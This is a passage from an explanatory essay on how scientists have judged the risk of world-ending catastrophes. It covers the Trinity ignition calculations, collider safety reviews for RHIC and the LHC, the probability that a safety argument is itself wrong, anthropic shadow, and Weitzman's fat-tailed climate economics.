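With the electrons included, the figure is about 1.5 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. The report added that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way, so Trinity fell short by a factor of more than a hundred million.

A reaction spreading through a big enough volume of hot air would also cool itself, because X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy. The report's abstract says this extra cooling rules out a chain reaction in air even for a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Wiescher and Langanke nevertheless infer that very large bombs remained a potential danger, quoting the report's remark that only bombs far larger than those then planned could reach the dangerous temperatures.

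The body of the report is more cautious than its abstract. The proof that a reaction would cool itself assumed that the reaction spread as a simple flat front, and the three physicists admitted a remote chance that more complicated burning could keep going. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought it "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

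The argument required only an upper limit on how often nitrogen nuclei could fuse, and the limit it used was generous. It did not depend on the exact rate, which, as Wiescher and Langanke correctly note, had not been measured in 1945. A greater weakness was that the physicists might not have thought of every way a reaction could spread.

### Later measurements and simulations

In 1952 a particle accelerator built to measure nitrogen fusion began operating at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alexander Zucker and his colleagues took the measurements, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion proved less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

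In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran new calculations in response. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the laboratory's director, describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, equivalent to 375 million tons of TNT. The simulation assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than it is, but the reaction in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. In a simulated sea with over a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the reaction added only 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton explosion.

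Batzel also gave an argument that is relevant to more complicated kinds of burning. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, the energy released could heat the air to an equilibrium temperature of only about 17 million degrees, at which more than 99% of the energy would be in radiation. The air would approach that temperature much faster than the nitrogen could burn. The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed a chain in which alpha particles from one reaction trigger the next. Batzel replied that the measured cross-sections were more than ten times too small to sustain this chain. He concluded that ignition of the air or sea was "completely impossible".

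These checks are much better evidence of safety than Trinity's outcome. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one test without a disaster excludes only risks above 95%.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

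No known calculation gives such a number. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In 1976, however, Bethe had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he apparently never corrected her in print. Horgan's retelling puts it at one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

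Suppose Compton did mean it. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people in six years, or more than 27,000 a day. By this count, the test was worth the risk if it was likely to shorten the war by even a day.

But the count leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Including 100 billion future people raises the expected loss to about 300,000 lives, roughly the death toll of eleven days of war, and including ten trillion raises it to 30 million. Whether a risk of three in a million is tolerable therefore depends largely on how much weight we give future generations. Kent argues for a far stricter limit.

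Compton also reportedly told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this is an absolute ban like the one Hans Jonas proposed, and it contradicts a limit of three in a million. The comparison was also out of date by the time of the test. In 1942 the physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. The alternatives in July 1945 were to keep fighting Japan without the bomb or to postpone the test until someone had measured nitrogen fusion. A delay would also have done harm, because people were still dying in the war.

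Compton could more honestly have said that known physics ruled out ignition by a wide margin, and that nobody could quantify the chance of a mistake in the argument. Physicists and philosophers later tried to deal with that chance more formally in the debate about particle colliders.

### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

In March 1946, before a series of tests in the Pacific, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that even the best human mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in such new territory. He thought the case for taking even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The blog essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has more recently suggested Trinity was reckless because the calculations could have contained an error. The essay replies that several of the best physicists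 of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together.

Eight years after Bridgman's letter, expert review did not prevent a serious error. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The fuel combined deuterium with lithium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. They expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it into tritium and helium and release another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more fuel than they had allowed for. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* states that the fallout caused radioactive poisoning in several hundred people.

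Castle Bravo supports Bridgman's general point, since in 1954 some of the world's leading weapons designers overlooked an important reaction in their fuel and so underestimated the power of fusion. Physicists had earlier overestimated how easy fusion would be to start. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with a fission bomb, but it turned out to be very difficult.

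Castle Bravo's error does not show that the ignition argument was equally fragile. One missing reaction could upset the Castle Bravo prediction because it was a best estimate, whereas the 1946 report set an upper limit. Overlooking a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei would hardly have mattered, because the report already assumed that every contact led to fusion and released 17.7 MeV. An error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 at 116 billion degrees, but would have done almost nothing to close the gap of a factor of a hundred million in the energy needed to reach that temperature. Castle Bravo is a good reason to look for kinds of burning that the report had not covered, as Livermore later did, but it is not evidence that the air was close to igniting.

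The 1946 approach of exaggerating the danger wherever there was doubt would have helped the planners at Bikini. They would have counted all the lithium as fuel instead of 40% of it, which raises the predicted yield from 6 megatons to 15. That figure matches the actual yield partly by luck, but it would have given them a reason to clear a much wider area.

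## Particle colliders and the fear of destroying the Earth

In 1999 physicists again had to ask whether an experiment could destroy the world. Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which accelerates gold nuclei to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In July *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who feared that the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another hypothetical danger, particles called strangelets, and the press took up the story. As the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. They finished it by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider.

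Before Trinity, physicists had only calculations. Brookhaven's panel could also cite a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply.

### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the panel's revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), dealt with black holes in a few lines. A black hole forms when matter is so dense that light cannot escape its gravity. On a scale where a black hole forms at 1, a deliberately exaggerated estimate for RHIC was 10⁻²².

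The panel also assessed the risk of vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The panel updated figures from Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 study of this possibility. It estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have taken place in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the panel put its risk of triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Counting only nuclei as heavy as gold, which are much rarer, raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

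The panel spent most of its effort on strangelets, which would be small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, the strange quark, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and remain harmlessly in the laboratory wall. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb the next. The panel knew of no absolute barrier that would stop this before the whole Earth had turned into strange matter.

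For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to come to rest, their most stable charge would have to be negative, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. The panel thought each condition unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets are cold and a collision is extremely hot, so making one this way would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

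A calculation shows how unlikely. Experiments at lower energies had found that each extra proton or neutron added to a clump makes it about 50 times rarer, and the panel assumed that each strange quark makes it another 5 times rarer. A typical dangerous strangelet would need 18 more particles than a two-particle nucleus, which nearly every collision produces, and 22 strange quarks:

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

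Over RHIC's lifetime, that comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The figure is only as reliable as the model, which the panel had extrapolated far beyond the small nuclei on which physicists had tested it.

### What the survival of the Moon and stars can show

The panel therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theory, and turned to the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Let *N* be the number of relevant cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon, and *p* the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet that survives. If *Np* were much larger than 1, the Moon would almost certainly have turned into strange matter by now. So *p* is probably no larger than about 1/*N*, and RHIC's total risk is no larger than about (2 × 10¹¹)/*N*.

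The difficulty is deciding which collisions are relevant. A cosmic ray hits the Moon from one side, so any strangelet it makes would usually fly off at high speed and might break up before it stopped. The panel allowed for this by dividing the number of collisions by a million. It then calculated bounds for four cases:

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Number after the allowance | Bound on RHIC's ten-year risk |
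|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

The panel favoured the first row because it expected strangelets to form more easily at low energies and thought iron heavy enough to stand in for gold. Both judgements are reasonable but theoretical, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. The physicist Adrian Kent stressed this dependence in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). If only collisions of gold with gold can make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival provides no useful bound.

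Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), theorists at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, were worried about the speed of the strangelets. Two beams meet head-on at RHIC, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest, whereas one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and be smashed to pieces. Their paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift until a new star swept them up. The strangelets would then consume the star, and astronomers would see something like a supernova.

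If each collision produces a slow strangelet with probability *p*, a typical star would contain about 10¹⁶*p* of them. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, formed over roughly 10¹⁰ years, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars a year. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy and would have noticed if half as many again had an unknown cause. Therefore

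2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* < 0.0025, so *p* < 10⁻¹⁹,

and RHIC's ten-year risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

This argument also has a gap. Wagner and Kent pointed out that a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. Such a strangelet could destroy the Earth if made in a laboratory, while strangelets made in space would decay harmlessly before a star formed. Jaffe and colleagues thought the idea highly contrived, but admitted that observation alone cannot provide an entirely satisfactory bound under such worst-case assumptions. They based their confidence in RHIC's safety on the theory.

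### Kent on acceptable risk

The first version of the panel's report, in 1999, had been much less careful. As Kent documents, the panel wrote that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But in that time RHIC would make 10¹⁹ collisions, and over that many collisions their bound does not exclude even a near-certain catastrophe.

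Kent later guessed that the panel was confused because the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against one possibility, that RHIC was almost certain to destroy the Earth. In that case, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be at least 10,000, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be 1, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. By the reasoning of the rule of three, 95% confidence would require making all the panel's lunar bounds three times weaker.

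Kent multiplied the bounds by the number of people alive, then about 6 billion. The bound of 2 in 100 million from Dar and colleagues leaves room for 120 expected deaths:

(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120.

The panel's weakest revised bound, 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it obvious that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

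De Rújula's criticism is fair if people read the product as a forecast. As with the rule of three, a bound is not an estimate, and Kent himself stressed that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. Kent objected to the claim that the bounds were reassuring on their own. Anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows, and few people would accept 120 expected deaths for the sake of particle physics.

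Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British policy on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's population of 6 billion gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an accident that kills everyone. Counting future generations, which he put at 10¹⁷ people over the next billion years, lowers the limit to about 10⁻²².

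Some physicists at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a laxer test that would allow any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by noting that everyone dies eventually. He took more seriously the objection that his own limits leave out the benefits of research. The chance that a discovery will one day save many lives could well exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But in that case, the laboratories should have defended the risk as worth taking instead of calling it negligible.

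After Kent's criticism, the panel removed its reassuring remarks about the bounds, tightened its calculations by a factor of ten and said it was not attempting to decide what risk would be acceptable. It now based its case on theory. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still had that version in April 2003, almost three years after collisions began.

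Combining theory with the bounds makes the risk look much smaller. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that dangerous strangelets are possible, the 120 expected deaths fall to about 0.0001. But someone then has to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned this problem into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a safety report never gives the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Either *X* happens and the argument is sound, or *X* happens and it is not:

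P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then

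P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

The chance of error is, if anything, higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%, far more than the bound they derived. The theory behind a calculation can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it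 was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it. Kent's critique also contained an error, giving the panel's weakest bound as twice its true value until he corrected it in 2015.

These error rates are only a rough guide to physics, and most errors in a safety report would not make the experiment dangerous. The result depends equally on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, for which there are no data. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the final risk in the example is two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. Their formula shows what a safety report leaves out, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate that chance.

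Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that such doubt can be raised against anything, since no argument is certain to be sound and nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that failing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. With a collider, there is at least a proposed mechanism. They also argue that a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, this would bring the contribution from error back down to one in a billion.

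But the arguments have to be independent. Kent had already warned that the cosmic-ray bounds and the theoretical case for RHIC's safety were not independent, because both relied on assumptions about how strangelets behave.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts. Its safety case had to change several times during construction, as Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. CERN replied in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once, by a process Stephen Hawking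 had predicted in the 1970s. But nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 a prominent physicist questioned the theory.

CERN then commissioned a study whose conclusions would hold even if Hawking was wrong. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first argued that tiny black holes should decay within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds whether or not Hawking's derivation was right. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law would forbid the decay of a black hole made from ordinary particles.

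Next they supposed that the black holes were stable anyway. Most would carry an electric charge from the quarks that formed them, and matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore come to rest inside the Earth or, if they were too heavy, inside the Sun, and both have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions.

The remaining possibility was a black hole that is stable yet somehow loses its charge. Such black holes would pass straight through the Earth if cosmic rays made them, but some made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay, so the Earth's survival is no evidence that they are safe. Giddings and Mangano found that the danger depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If it is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to grow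 large, even at the fastest possible rate. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in white dwarfs, the very dense remains of burnt-out stars, and in even denser neutron stars, and would have consumed them long ago, even at the slowest possible rate. Yet astronomers see white dwarfs and neutron stars more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every distance is either too short to be dangerous or incompatible with the existence of these old stars.

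CERN's official assessment relied on the work of Giddings and Mangano, who concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) added that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth alone had already equalled about 100,000 LHC programmes. It also used measurements from RHIC, which matched a simple model of how hot matter produces particles. According to that model, the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) extended the analysis of black holes to a proposed machine with seven times the LHC's energy.

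Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for this design, in which each argument serves as a backup if the previous one fails, but they did not think the safety report alone justified starting the LHC. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the report has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the report were flawed would have to be below about 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure.

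That seems too harsh. The layered study itself supports a low figure, since its first layers would have to fail in a very particular way before the safety case depended on the evidence from stars, and that evidence would then have to be misleading too. But Ord and colleagues were right that the assessment needed reviewers from outside particle physics. They suggested one team to make the case for safety and another to attack it, much as Kent had done on his own.

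### A catastrophe that nobody could record

All these bounds depend on things that have not happened, and such records can mislead because observers can exist only where no catastrophe has wiped them out. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, people in the surviving regions would find no catastrophe in their past. The bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on vacuum decay is the most exposed to this problem, because a bubble moving at the speed of light gives no warning, so nobody can see that it has destroyed somewhere else.

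For the other dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom recommended looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and very old stars are common. The white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano cited are evidence of the same kind.

Tegmark and Bostrom estimated an upper limit on the rate of vacuum decay from the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, the chance that a region is still intact after a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time between catastrophes. When *τ* is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. Astronomers had estimated how many habitable planets formed at each time, and by those estimates the Earth formed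 too late for a high rate of destruction to be likely. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that *τ* exceeds 1.1 billion years. They then used the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders to put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent disputed both steps in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He argued that a strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. Young and old planets are equally likely to survive such dangers for any given time, so the formation date cannot be used to estimate the risk. He added that, on its most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000. The first objection does little to weaken the longer version of the paper he was criticizing,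 which uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, where a bubble would indeed prevent later planets from forming. The second matters for strangelets but not for vacuum decay, because natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by a factor of far more than 1,000 even if only gold is counted.

In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the general problem "anthropic shadow". Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a certain kind of impact, and nine in ten such impacts prevent observers from ever evolving. Fifty planets escape the impact, five suffer it and still produce observers, and 45 stay empty. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the impact in their geological record. Observers who estimate the danger from their own past will put it at 9% when it is 50%.

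The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is not a genuine bias. If we add 100 safer planets, where the impact has a 1% chance, 99 of them have observers with a clean record, compared with 50 of the dangerous ones. Someone who sees a clean record but does not know which group they belong to should therefore favour the safer group by about two to one, which matches the ordinary calculation. The shadow appears only if people treat their own existence as guaranteed and ignore how unlikely it was on a dangerous planet. The philosopher John Leslie compared this to a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed the alternative, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

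Thomas's conclusion seems right for people who were alive when a danger began, such as everyone who has lived through the years since RHIC started. It is more contested for the distant past. Some philosophers hold that if the universe is so large that observers were bound to arise somewhere, our own existence is little evidence of how dangerous our surroundings are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the effect barely changed their bounds on natural extinction, which suggests that the dispute often matters less in practice than in principle.

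### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop American agencies from taking part in the LHC until the agencies had reviewed its safety. The judge dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the project, so American environmental law did not require a review. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm" and that a speculative fear does not entitle anyone to sue.

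European courts also refused to act. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt the LHC. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to intervene. It held that a complainant must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the feared disaster, however large, since otherwise anyone could block research by imagining something terrible enough.

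The German rule is a sensible filter, and it requires a plausible mechanism rather than statistics. The American courts did not examine the physics. Johnson points out that courts have the power to stop activities that endanger life. In a 1946 ruling on coal mining beneath a railway, a federal appeals court wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Applied literally, that standard would stop the railway as well as the mine, because running trains also puts lives at some risk.

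In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson had begun to study how judges might handle such a case. He thinks judges cannot check the physics and should not rely on a probability smaller than the chance of a mistake in deriving it. They should instead examine the people and institutions behind the safety case. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked there. John Ellis, one of them, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", though he added that the public was entitled to see the arguments. CERN's chief scientist said its officials had been told to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. Johnson also recommends comparing what physicists say in defence of an experiment with what they say about the same theories elsewhere.

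Such facts are a good reason to raise one's estimate of P(not *A*), the chance that a safety argument is flawed, but they are not evidence of how dangerous the experiment is if the argument fails. A judge who followed Johnson's advice might also have trouble finding untainted witnesses, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN.

The American judge Richard Posner wanted to quantify the risk and settle the question before it reached a court. In *Catastrophe* (2004) he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered a conservative estimate. If RHIC had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, which the laboratory would have to weigh against the value of its discoveries. Because the probability was a guess, the result only illustrates the method. Posner also proposed a federal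 board, which Congress never created, to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival.

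## Extreme warming in the economics of climate change

Climate scientists have far more data on warming than physicists had on strangelets. Air trapped in Antarctic ice preserves an 800,000-year record of the atmosphere, and for nearly all that time carbon dioxide stayed roughly between 180 and 280 parts per million (ppm). It has now passed 420 ppm. Past measurements become a less reliable guide as the climate moves further outside its old range, so the evidence is weakest for the extreme warming that would do the most damage.

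Much of the dispute concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if CO₂ doubles and stays doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but said it could not exclude substantially higher values. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that those higher values could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis because nobody can measure how likely they are.

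### Thin and fat tails

In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster. A normal variable exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021). In a fat-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto distribution, the probability falls more slowly, as a power of the size of the event. Deaths in epidemics may also be fat-tailed.

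*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) fits one curve of each type to climate sensitivity. Both curves give a 50% chance that it is above 3°C and a 15% chance that it is above 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail (Pareto) | Thin tail (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

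At 10°C the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 20,000. If that much warming would cost $1,000 trillion, the expected loss is about $14 trillion under the fat tail and $700 million under the thin one. But the curves match where scientists have most of their evidence, and measuring the middle of the range better would do little to show which tail is right.

### The tail probabilities from 22 studies

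Weitzman first made his case in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In each of 22 published studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited, he looked up the value that sensitivity had an estimated 5% chance of exceeding. The average of these values was 7°C and the median was 6.4°C. He concluded that there was roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

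He then accounted for the extra greenhouse gas that warming releases from thawing soils and the seabed. Without feedbacks, a doubling of CO₂ would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − *f*). A sensitivity of 10°C corresponds to *f* = 0.88. One study had estimated that this gas adds 0.067 to *f*, which raises the total from 10°C to 1.2/0.053, or about 22.6°C. The same addition raises 7°C to 11.5°C but 3°C to only 3.6°C, so it matters mainly at the high sensitivities in the tail.

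Weitzman rounded these results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries. He called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and said that nobody could know the true figures. He also rejected treating such probabilities as zero merely because they are statistically indistinguishable from it. He argued that a vaguer tail is more worrying for anyone averse to risk.

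### The dismal theorem

Weitzman backed this claim with a result he named the dismal theorem. Let *C* be consumption per person about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set at 1. Let *y* = ln *C*, so *y* = 0 means no change and *y* = −4.6 means a loss of 99%.

Suppose *y* follows a normal distribution with a known average but an unknown spread, *s*. In Weitzman's model, *s* roughly represents climate sensitivity because it determines how far emissions might move consumption from its expected level. People have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations, *n*. They start with a prior proportional to *s*⁻ᵏ, where a larger *k* expresses more initial confidence that *s* is small, and revise it as the observations come in.

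No finite number of observations can rule out a large *s*. A forecast of *y* therefore has to average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The average is a different curve, called Student's *t*, whose tail is fat. Far from the centre, the probability density of a fall of size |*y*| is proportional to

|*y*|⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾.

More data make this tail thinner, but it remains a power law however many observations there are.

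The next ingredient is a utility function, which measures how well off people are at each level of consumption. Economists often use

*U*(*C*) = *C*¹⁻ᶯ/(1 − *η*),

where *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* = 2, a common choice, then *U* = −1/*C*, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The loss from a fall in consumption is then about 1/*C*, or *e*^|*y*|. To get the expected loss, multiply this by the probability density and add up over all possible falls:

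∫ *e*^|*y*| |*y*|⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ d|*y*| = ∞.

The probability shrinks as a power while the loss grows exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected loss is infinite. In his own version, Weitzman calculates how much people would give up now for one extra, certain unit of future consumption, and that amount is also infinite.

The infinity comes only from extraordinary collapses in consumption. If *n* + *k* = 10, the product inside the integral keeps shrinking until |*y*| = 10, when consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's level. Everyone would have starved long before then. Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tied it to the amount that people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if they value a life at 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times, perhaps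 because civilisation is at stake.

The answer is now finite but depends heavily on the floor. Weitzman calculated that people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe with the higher value, and 33% with the lower one. He described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with no known limit on the damage. Unlike most arguments for precaution, it uses the economist's own method of expected utility and doesn't require a special rule for catastrophes.

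### Nordhaus's objections

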